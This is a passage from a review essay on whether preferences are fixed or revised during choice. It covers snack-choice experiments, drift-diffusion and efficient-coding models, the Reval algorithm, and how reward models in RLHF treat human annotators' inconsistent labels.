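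There is a simpler explanation, based on Chen and Risen's argument. If a person rejects a snack for one she rated much higher, we learn almost nothing new about how much she likes it. If she rejects it for one she rated about the same, she probably likes it a little less than her first rating suggested, so her next rating will tend to be lower. The worst snack should therefore get a higher second rating when the best one was rated much higher, even if nobody's values have changed. A group that chose after both ratings would have shown how much of the effect this explains.

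Lee is an author of all four of these papers, and all of them are about food. Research on other kinds of decision is also relevant to parts of the model. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, 34 people made two decisions in a row about a stimulus. They changed their answer 20.5% of the time when they had been less confident in the first one and 12.0% of the time when they had been more confident, even though the researchers had matched the two sets of trials for the difference between the stimuli. This fits the idea that people use low confidence as a reason to reconsider. But the less confident answers may also have been wrong more often, so a second look could have corrected more of them even if confidence played no part.

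## Noise models and values that drift, 2016–2026

The tests of metacognitive control did not rule out the simpler explanation that people have fixed values and compare them noisily. Drift-diffusion models turn this idea into exact predictions about choices and response times, and they have been the standard account of quick choices between snacks.

### From noisy evidence to a choice

Suppose the woman values the chocolate more than the other snack. As she looks at them, she gathers noisy evidence about which is better and keeps a running total, x. It starts at 0 and rises on average by v per second, called the drift rate, while random noise adds a variance of s² per second. She takes the chocolate if x reaches a, and the other snack if x reaches −a. *ResponseRank (2025)*, a paper on using response times to measure how strong preferences are, gives the usual form of the drift rate as v =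 β(uA − uB), where uA and uB are the fixed values of the chocolate and the other snack.

To find how often she takes the chocolate, consider the quantity exp(−2vx/s²). Its average stays constant while she deliberates, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. It starts at 1, since x starts at 0. So if she ends at the chocolate's bound with probability P,

P × exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − P) × exp(2av/s²) = 1,

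which gives

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²)).

On average, x finishes at aP − a(1 − P), or a(2P − 1). Since it travels there at an average speed of v, the mean decision time is

T = a(2P − 1)/v.

T is new, but the formula for P is again the Bradley–Terry rule, with the bound and the noise determining how sharply choices depend on the difference in value.

Take the two pairs from the metacognitive control example, 70 against 65 and 70 against 40, and let each point of difference add 0.05 to the drift rate, with s = 1:

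| Pair | Drift rate | Bound 1: takes the better snack | Bound 1: mean time | Bound 1.5: takes the better snack | Bound 1.5: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (70, 65) | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 s | 68% | 2.15 s |
| Easy (70, 40) | 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 s | 99% | 0.98 s |

Seeing the snacks and pressing a key might add another half second. With the lower bound, she picks the snack she values less in 38% of close choices, although her values never change. A higher bound makes her more accurate but more than doubles the time she takes on the close pair.

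In this simple version, right and wrong choices take the same time on average. In real data, choices that agree with the ratings are usually faster than those that don't, even when the gap between the ratings is the same. Zylberberg and colleagues therefore let the bounds move closer together as time passes, so that late choices need less evidence and are wrong more often. Another remedy is to let the drift rate vary from one choice to the next. But if the drift rate reflects value, this comes close to giving up the assumption that values are fixed.

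### When comparing noisily is the best policy

A good fit doesn't explain why people would decide this way. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) worked out the best way to choose between two options when the decision-maker can't observe their true rewards directly. Thinking gives her noisy evidence about both rewards, but each second of it subtracts a fixed amount from what she gains. She should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in her choice is larger than that loss.

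If she chooses now, she expects a reward equal to the larger of her two estimates. If both estimates rise by 10 points, choosing now becomes worth 10 points more, and so does waiting, because she will receive one of the two rewards either way. The increase doesn't affect whether she should choose or wait, so she only needs to track the difference between the estimates, as in a drift-diffusion model.

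The bounds should also close in over time. Suppose her estimate of a snack's value starts with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points), and each second of evidence also has a variance of 400. After t seconds, the remaining variance is 400/(1 + t). The first second cuts it from 400 to 200, but the tenth only from 40 to about 36. By then more thought will hardly change her estimates, so she should settle for a small lead.

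The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that each second of delay takes the same amount off the reward. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* considers what happens if delay instead reduces the reward proportionally. A delay that takes off 5% removes 4 points from a snack worth 80 but only 1 point from a snack worth 20, so people should choose faster when the snacks are better. Lee found this pattern in choices among three options.

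Tajima and colleagues also assume that the true rewards stay constant during each choice. Their proof therefore shows that drift-diffusion is a sensible way to compare fixed values, but not that values are fixed. They use "noise" broadly. One of their examples is a diner who thinks through the features of a dish one by one. This is very close to what Lee and Daunizeau call re-evaluation, except that the diner is getting closer to a value that already existed. If she remembered her conclusion, she would rate the dish differently afterwards.

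### Noise from limited capacity

Drift-diffusion models usually leave the source of the noise open. In *Efficient coding of subjective value*, Polanía, Woodford and Ruff (2019) derive the noise from a limit on how precisely the brain can represent anything. A neuron can fire only within a certain range, so it can't give every possible value a clearly distinct response. To lose as little information as possible, the brain should make the finest distinctions among the values it meets most often. Researchers first developed this theory, called efficient coding, for vision and other senses.

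Suppose the brain places each snack on an internal scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of snacks that are worth less, and every reading of this scale has an error of 0.02. If snack values average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, that error equals about 0.8 points for a snack worth 60 and about 5.6 points for a snack worth 90. The error is larger at 90 because few snacks are worth that much, so a small step on the internal scale covers a large range of values.

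In this theory, the woman has no direct access to what the chocolate is worth to her. Each time she rates it or considers choosing it, she gets a new noisy reading and combines it with what she knows about snacks in general. Ratings and choices should therefore be unreliable for the same reason. In the first experiment, 38 people rated 64 supermarket foods twice, without knowing in advance about the second round, and then chose between pairs. They were less likely to choose the food they had rated higher on average when their ratings of the two foods had varied more, and people whose ratings varied more overall also chose less consistently. The values from a model fitted only to the ratings predicted the choices better than those from rival models.

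This fits the noise account, but it would also happen if people's values changed. If someone keeps reconsidering a food, they will rate it differently on two occasions, and their choices involving it will be harder to predict.

In a third, more telling experiment, 24 people saw each food for 0.9 seconds in one round of ratings and 2.6 seconds in the other. Less time should make their readings of value noisier, and the theory predicts which way the ratings will then shift. For a food slightly better than usual, the internal scale is coarser above its value than below, so upward errors are larger than downward ones and the average estimate is too high. For unusually good or bad foods, people rely on their expectations, which pull the estimate back towards what is usual. Ratings after short viewings showed both shifts. Random drift in values would not be expected to produce this pattern. But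 the ratings were made within seconds of seeing a food, and Polanía and colleagues themselves suppose that people build each estimate from memories they sample while looking.

*Endogenous precision of the number sense* argues that the brain devotes more resources to precision when the task makes it worthwhile. If so, a noise model can also explain why people put more effort into choosing among foods they will have to eat, a finding that had seemed to support metacognitive control.

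### How much disagreement stable preferences allow

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) use lotteries to make a broader case for noise. People often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. The paper shows that the usual test, which treats any difference between choices and prices as a sign of unstable preferences, is wrong. Suppose everyone prefers the safe bet, chooses it 90% of the time, and prices it higher only 60% of the time because pricing is harder. The two methods then differ by 30 percentage points, although nobody's preference has changed.

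Stable preferences require only that a person who chooses the safe bet more than half the time also prices it higher more than half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations a group of such people could produce, and compared them with the results of 323 earlier experiments and another 424 in which the same people had done both tasks. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second fell outside the permitted range by more than chance would explain.

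That result is weak evidence for noise, because the permitted range covers half of all possible results, so the test can easily miss real instability. When the researchers linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The failures did not follow the familiar pattern, as choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

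O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a rejection may only mean that the bell curves were a bad assumption. Still, preferences in the same data looked stable under a weak test and unstable under a strong one, which is a reason not to conclude much from the many experiments whose results noise can explain.

### Drift-diffusion against metacognitive control

In an appendix to *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, Lee and Daunizeau compared their model directly with two drift-diffusion models. All three used the first ratings, the certainty ratings and the type of choice. Lee and Daunizeau fitted each model to a person's response times alone, and then used it to predict that person's changes of mind. The table shows how the correlation between model and data differed from that of the metacognitive model:

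| Drift-diffusion model | Response times | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty raises the drift rate | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Certainty reduces the noise | +0.11 | −0.10 |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the smallest only just (p = 0.046). The second drift-diffusion model also predicted slower decisions when people were more certain, but real people were slightly faster. If we halve s² for the close pair above, her mean decision time rises from 0.98 to 1.85 seconds, because with less noise the total takes longer to reach a bound.

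The comparison doesn't support the view that fixed values explain how long people take to choose while changing values explain what they choose. The drift-diffusion models treated people's first ratings as their true values, and a version that allowed for error in those ratings might have predicted the apparent changes of mind better. The models that did worse combined the assumptions of fixed values, accurate first ratings and constant bounds.

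The advantage in response times doesn't favour fixed values either. The equations don't require the drift rate to come from the first ratings, or to stay the same the next time a snack appears. Zylberberg and colleagues built a drift-diffusion model with changing values, and this model fitted choices and response times better than the fixed-value version for all 30 participants.

### Updating the values after each choice

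The prices people had stated beforehand predicted only 64% of their later choices in a brain scanner. For all but four people, Zylberberg and colleagues predicted a person's choices better by using that person's choices between other pairs than by using the stated prices.

They then wrote an algorithm called Reval, which starts from the stated prices. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same fixed amount. This amount is the one that best explains each person's choices, and it averaged $0.18. Suppose the woman offers $1.50 for the chocolate and $1.35 for the orange, and then takes the orange. Reval raises the orange to $1.53 and lowers the chocolate to $1.32, so it predicts that she will take the orange again if the pair comes back.

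The updated values explained the choices much better than the stated prices, which added nothing significant when both were in the same regression. The updated values also separated slow decisions from fast ones better, which is a useful check because Reval uses only the choices, not how long they took. Some decisions that looked hard according to the stated prices turned out to be easy.

### Could Reval improve on values that never moved?

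Chess federations raise a player's rating after a win and lower it after a loss. If a strong newcomer's first rating is too low, these updates will improve predictions of her results even though her skill never changes. Reval's updates could improve predictions in the same way. If the woman always liked the orange more than her first price implied, each choice of the orange would move its value in the model closer to how much she already liked it. This applies Chen and Risen's argument about noisy ratings to a long series of choices.

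The first control doesn't answer this objection because it assumes that people state their values accurately. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated people whose choices depended on their stated prices plus noise, and for them the best step size was close to zero. So Reval doesn't produce false changes in value from noisy choices, at least when the stated prices are accurate.

The pairs that appeared twice provide much better evidence. Across 1,726 repetitions, people were more likely to repeat their answer when the two showings were closer together (p < 0.0001), which fixed values with independent errors can't explain. Inaccurately stated prices can't explain it either, because the analysis compares choices only with other choices.

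A further control was to run Reval backwards, from the last choice to the first. If the algorithm merely corrects bad starting prices, the order of the choices shouldn't matter, because they are all evidence about the same fixed values. Reval explained the choices better in their true order (p < 0.0001).

That rules out fixed values with independent errors, but it's less clear that choosing moved the values. The order of the choices would also matter if values drifted on their own. The stated prices would then be closest to what people wanted at the start of the session, and running Reval backwards would match those prices with the end. If so, the stated prices should predict early choices better than late ones. A reviewer of the paper by Zylberberg and colleagues suggested checking this, and the difference was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.32). The data may have been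 too sparse to detect it.

The backwards test also failed to replicate in one of the experiments they reanalysed. It worked in data from Folke and colleagues (2016), in which people chose between every pair of 16 snacks twice. In data from Sepulveda and colleagues (2020), Reval improved the predictions but did equally well forwards and backwards. Participants in that experiment alternated between picking the snack they liked more and picking the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues reasonably suspect that this disturbed the pattern, but nobody has tested the idea.

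Another reviewer pointed out that values might both move and become more precise. Even the backward version of Reval beat the stated prices, as expected if it were partly correcting measurement errors. Zylberberg and colleagues answered that drifting values alone can produce this result, but they accept that errors in the stated prices may contribute. The $0.18 estimate of how much each choice changes a value may therefore include an unknown amount of correction for those errors.

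The same doubt applies to the brain scans. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks how much people value things, followed the updated values even after the researchers controlled for the stated prices. But the change in value, meaning the difference between the updated values and the stated prices, had no effect that survived correction across the whole brain. The updated values would also track the activity more closely if they were just better measurements of values that stayed fixed.

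### Errors that last

Someone who attributes reversals to noise can instead assume that errors persist from one choice to the next, as in Zylberberg and colleagues' correlated-noise model. Each sample of a snack's value in this model resembles the previous one, and when the snack reappears in a later choice, the samples continue from where they stopped. After one second of sampling, the correlation with the starting point averaged only about 0.11, yet the model reproduced the positive Reval steps, the better separation of slow and fast decisions, and the advantage of the true order.

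In this model, the samples for each snack vary around a fixed average, the price the person first stated. Taken literally, the model has fixed values and persistent noise, but Zylberberg and colleagues use it to represent a changing state of mind.

The mathematics is the same on both readings. Suppose the woman likes two snacks equally on average, but at any moment a passing influence tips her towards one of them. If the influence has a bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of ρ between two occasions, she gives the same answer both times with probability

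1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0, that is 50%, rising to 67% with ρ = 0.5 and 86% with ρ = 0.9. The formula holds whether the influence is a slow fluctuation in her neurons or a craving she could report. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* likewise allows the variability in its random utility model to come from shifting attention, rules of thumb or neuronal noise.

Calling the influence noise implies that the choice was a mistake, whereas calling it a craving implies that she got what she wanted. Choices alone don't show which description is right, but other evidence could make one more plausible. A craving for salt should raise the value of crisps, pretzels and peanuts together, so choosing crisps over chocolate should predict choosing pretzels over biscuits a minute later. The model's errors are separate for each snack, so they would not produce this pattern. An experimenter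 could also create or satisfy the craving and see whether choices change accordingly.

A reviewer suggested another possible link between successive choices, in which values stay fixed but people start each decision leaning, out of habit, towards the snack they chose before. With decision bounds at 1 and −1 and two equally good snacks, a starting point of 0.2 would make someone choose the favoured snack 60% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues agree that this could explain their results, and present their own model only to show that drifting values can also explain them. They add that judgements with a correct answer, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, also depend on earlier judgements. A link between successive answers is therefore not enough to show that values have changed.

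All of these experiments used food, and participants ate nothing until the end. Outside the laboratory, eating one orange usually makes the next less appealing. That would also be a change in value, but in the opposite direction to the one assumed in Reval.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Reval works best for most people when the chosen snack's value rises by more than the rejected one's falls. Zylberberg and colleagues suggested that this happens because people look longer at what they choose. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) later cast some doubt on that explanation in *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, which reanalysed the eye movements of 39 hungry people choosing snacks. If looking at a snack multiplies its value, the last glance should matter more when both snacks are very appealing, and people should look especially long at the chosen snack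 when they had rated it lower, but neither effect appeared.

They then tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. People decide first, and their eyes move to the chosen snack before they press the key. This explained why people tend to choose the snack they looked at last, although it didn't fully explain the link between choice and total looking time. Some of the looking therefore probably comes after the decision. The same problem affects Voigt and colleagues' finding that people who looked longer at the snack they chose priced it higher afterwards. The study measured gaze before the key press, but some of that gaze may have come after the decision.

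Lee and Pezzulo asked what a drift-diffusion model needs to reproduce the spreading of alternatives. In the ordinary version, only noise can produce it. They compared this version with one that treats pleasure and nutrition as separate sources of evidence, and with another in which one of these starts to count before the other, so the drift rate changes during the decision.

The separate attributes matter because spreading is greater when each option is better on a different one. A chocolate bar and an orange may be as close in overall value as two chocolate bars, but the ratings of the first pair tend to move further apart. The two pairs are equivalent in a model with a single number for each snack. A noise model could explain the difference by assuming that people rate snacks less reliably when taste and health conflict. But if the ratings are unreliable because people weigh taste and health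 differently from one moment to the next, this noise is hard to distinguish from a changing value.

None of this shows that choosing changes values. In the model with lasting errors, the outcome of a choice has no effect on a snack's value. The chosen snack tends to be one whose value happened to be high at the time, and it stays high for a while. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences (2026)* formalises this distinction. When past behaviour also shapes how preferences evolve, the resulting choices can follow patterns that no model with independently changing preferences could reproduce. Nobody has yet looked for such patterns in choices between snacks. A simple first step would be to show people the same pair twice, twenty minutes apart, with half the participants choosing between those snacks and others in the interval and the rest doing something unrelated.

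## Human feedback read as a fixed preference plus noise, 2017–2026

AI developers collect the same kind of data as the snack experiments, in which a person picks one of two options. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of learning from such choices, treats each choice as a noisy reading of a fixed preference.

In RLHF, human annotators first compare two answers to a request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers. The AI system then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators see only a small share of the answers, so errors in the reward model also affect answers that no person has judged.

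Developers assume a fixed preference when they train the reward model. They assume that annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the scores of answers A and B, rA and rB, in place of the fixed values. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the sum of −log P over all the recorded choices, where P is the probability that the rule gives to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the rule gives A a probability of 0.69. A choice of A then adds 0.37 to the sum and a choice of B adds 1.17, so the less likely choice has a larger effect on the scores.

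If 70% of annotators pick A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. As with the students choosing between London and Paris, the gap doesn't show whether annotators wavered, disagreed with each other or changed their minds while reading.

Paul Christiano and colleagues, who applied this approach to video games and simulated robots in 2017, added a separate term for mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, mistakes become almost impossible when one option is much better, but people sometimes give the wrong answer even then. The researchers therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time:

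P(A over B) = 0.9/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))) + 0.05.

P can no longer fall below 0.05, so one wrong label adds at most 3.0 to the sum, however large the gap. This protects the reward model from slips, but it treats an annotator who has reconsidered the same as one who pressed the wrong button.

### Is there a preference to measure?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They describe a range that starts with answers from people who have no opinion and respond only because someone asked. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Constructed preferences, in the middle of the range, carry some information but depend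 on what the question brings to mind. Settled preferences, at the other end, survive a delay or a change of wording and predict what people do.

To place a label on this range, they suggest repeating the question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, or comparing a person's responses to different questions about the same value. These checks can't detect every problem. Two annotators can each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

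Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, in which someone had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 cases as reflecting no preference, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

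The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people repeat a score. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of what people could have preferences about. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in the no-preference group because they could think of no reason to rate such a reply high or low. Someone who found the greeting pleasant at first and tiresome the third time would be put in that group too.

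Their wider count of inconsistent ratings is also hard to interpret. In the main analysis, 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs did. The rate in that check was almost the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) as for identical ones (54.8%). The researchers matched prompts but not answers, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores.

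### Removing the inconsistent raters

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings to get an inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

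The appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines the two. Some verdicts would also flip if raters were removed at random, but the paper doesn't report how many. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, for which a few ratings can change the majority.

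A more basic problem is that nobody rated the same prompt twice. Suppose one person gives 95 to every prompt about children's safety, while another gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a predator's. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, but she may have read the prompts more carefully. The ratio could therefore partly separate people who judge by topic from people who judge by detail, which would help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

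Comparing differently worded prompts is more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the same data that they considered equivalent in meaning. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 22% for requests to reverse-engineer an app, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two app prompts had almost equal average ratings (48 and 49), so some people rated one higher and some the other. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference between requests the researchers considered equivalent.

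### Asking the same person again

The simplest check is to have annotators label the same items twice, but few published datasets include repeat labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to questions they had really asked, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be chance.

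The 68% is consistent with fixed preferences and independent errors, because someone who picks the answer she prefers 80% of the time would choose the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But annotators could also say the answers were about the same, so some of the other 32% may have been ties the second time rather than reversals.

Other studies have repeated different tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were. Annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) identified techniques of social influence in text, and those in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story.

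| Task | Repeated by | Agreement with their own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 10 people, after three days | 68% preferred the same answer |
| Rating similarity from 1 to 5 | 8 people, at least 12 items later | 67–79% identical, all within one point |
| Identifying influence techniques | Experts and non-experts | 0.51 for experts, 0.39 for others (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
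| Scoring subjectivity | 2 people, 250 texts | Moderate correlation |
| Dividing and labelling myths | 1 reader, after months | Mostly the same boundaries, different labels |

People seem more likely to give the same judgment twice when they judge something visible on the page, such as how alike two texts are or where a passage ends, than when they interpret a passage or choose between two answers of similar quality. However, the interval between the first and second judgments also differs, and someone rating similarity may remember a pair from a dozen items earlier.

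Agreement between people supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because two people with firm but opposite tastes can each be consistent and still disagree every time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports agreed more about law (0.50) and science (0.48) than about daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), on a scale where 0 is chance.

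Some changed labels look like improvements. After the second round of the Estonian project, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with her own first scores. If their values had stayed fixed and their errors had stayed the same size, each annotator should have matched her earlier self at least as well as she matched the other annotator. The annotators had either become more careful or come to agree on what "subjective" means.

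Shvets also found that the reader went through much the same sequence of labels each time, but started them one step earlier or later. Random slips would not produce this pattern, though one reader is weak evidence for a general claim.

### Error, no opinion or a revised view

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday. She may have a fixed preference and have made a mistake on one of those days, she may have no preference, or she may have changed her mind.

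A third label would help. If her preference is fixed and her errors are independent, the sequences A, B, A and A, B, B are equally likely, so her third answer should match Thursday's half the time. The same is true if she has no opinion and answers at random. If she revised her view and the revision lasted, she should choose B again more than half the time. Overall agreement can help separate error from no opinion, since random answers to a two-option question match only half the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has only two labels for each pair, so its data can't be used for this test.

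Inconsistency by itself doesn't show that a preference is missing. In the formal version of their framework, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that each person has either one fixed preference about an item or none, and they treat low consistency over time as a sign that the person has none. They recommend excluding inconsistent labels or giving them less weight. But someone who thought harder the second time and reached a lasting conclusion would also look inconsistent by this measure, and developers might discard her better answer along with the worse one.

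The researchers accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. They object to treating all inconsistency this way, since some of it may come from people with no view at all, and some from features, such as wording, that the reward model should not learn.

### Different answers from the same values

People can also change their labels without making an error or changing what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost points for moving. One route might earn more points in the part shown, while the other showed better decisions given what lay ahead. The researchers set the points, so what counted as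 success stayed the same.

Showing people the relevant totals, or training them to judge by one standard, brought their choices much closer to that standard. Changing only the question had a significant effect only for some standards in some settings. Someone who switches routes after such a change may just be answering a different question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls designing these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not studied small changes well.

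There is less evidence that the order of the answers matters to human annotators. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no overall tendency to choose the first or the second response (p = 0.59), though individual annotators could still lean in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, as we'd expect if they found those pairs hard.

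Beliefs about the AI system can matter too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of driving videos and told them their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, some participants saw the self-driving car drive well, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither.

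After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Because the groups contained different people, the experiment didn't show anyone reversing a preference.

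The researchers' explanation is that people consider what the car will do next. A fast route close to a cliff is a good choice only if the car can follow it. Someone who learns more about the car could therefore change her label without changing how much she cares about speed and safety. But the crash video may also have made danger more vivid, which would be closer to a constructed preference. People who saw it wrote more critically about the car's skills, but this is consistent with either explanation.

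### Swapping the chosen answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the choice-blindness method, in which experimenters secretly swap what people chose, to human feedback on AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had supposedly selected on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

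Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected. But their explanations suggest that many remembered something of their real choice:

| Explanation after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of the 91% may have noticed and said nothing. The page also showed only one answer, with no identifying letter, so people had to recognise an unfamiliar text they had just read.

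Wu argues that people corrupt the training data when they don't notice that their chosen answer has been swapped, or notice but don't object. This doesn't follow for ordinary annotation, where the platform records the label when the person chooses and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. A person may forget within a second which answer she picked and still have picked the one she preferred. Failing to notice would do more damage where developers train on people's written reasons, or ask annotators to confirm earlier choices and replace the original labels with the new responses.

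The experiment also does not show that the preferences changed, because Wu, unlike Johansson and colleagues in their experiment with faces, did not ask people to choose again. Wu leaves the stability of repeated preferences to future work. The 42 explanations that fit the swapped answer show that people can readily justify a choice they didn't make, which is a good reason to be cautious about using such explanations to tell errors from revised values.

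### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

To see what unreliable labels would do in training, Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on labels left unchanged. These are the results for the smaller one:

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the original model |
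|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy fell. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 33% were wrong for the larger one.

This is roughly what the noise account predicts. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose A over B. If a quarter of the labels are swapped at random, 60% still favour A (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The best-fitting gap between their scores falls from 0.85 to 0.41, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random errors reverse the order only if more than half the labels are wrong.

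Wu also tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. Another AI model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. But this model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

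Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23% of the rankings. Wu takes this as a warning, because people are least sure about close pairs.

But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, which is more extreme than wavering. Annotators who can't decide between two answers would pick each about half the time. Their labels would give the reward model little information about that pair, but would not consistently train it toward the opposite preference.

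A change that many annotators share could be closer to Wu's experiment. Suppose comparing answers side by side leads most people to care more about detail than they would when reading one answer alone. Their labels would then shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels the same way would not average out the shift.

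## Learning from labels that may be re-evaluations, 2022–2026

Suppose 100 annotators compare two chatbot answers, and 71 prefer A while 29 prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9, whether individual annotators wavered or they disagreed with each other. A week later, the developer asks the same people again. If they all share one fixed preference and each label contains a new random error, each person has a 59% chance (0.71² + 0.29²) of repeating her label. If each annotator instead thought about the pair, reached a view and kept it, nearly all of them will repeat their labels, and the split reflects real disagreement.

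Real cases can fall anywhere between these extremes. Let p be one annotator's own chance of choosing A, which averages 0.71 across annotators. She repeats her label with probability p² + (1 − p)², and averaging this over everyone gives

repetition rate = 0.59 + 2 × (variance of p).

A repetition rate of 80% would put the variance at about 0.106, roughly half the largest value that a 71–29 split allows.

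People may also repeat a label because they remember it, so the delay has to be long enough for them to forget. Even perfect repetition wouldn't show that anyone had re-evaluated, since annotators who had held their views all along would repeat them too. To find out whether annotators formed their views during the comparison, a developer would also need ratings and a control group like those in the snack experiments.

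### Repeated judgments about kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of data this test needs. The researchers asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to keep people from recognising the repeated pairs.

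On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who does so 20% of the time, if asked about the same pair twice, will give the same answer both times only about 68% of the time, much less often than someone with a settled view would.

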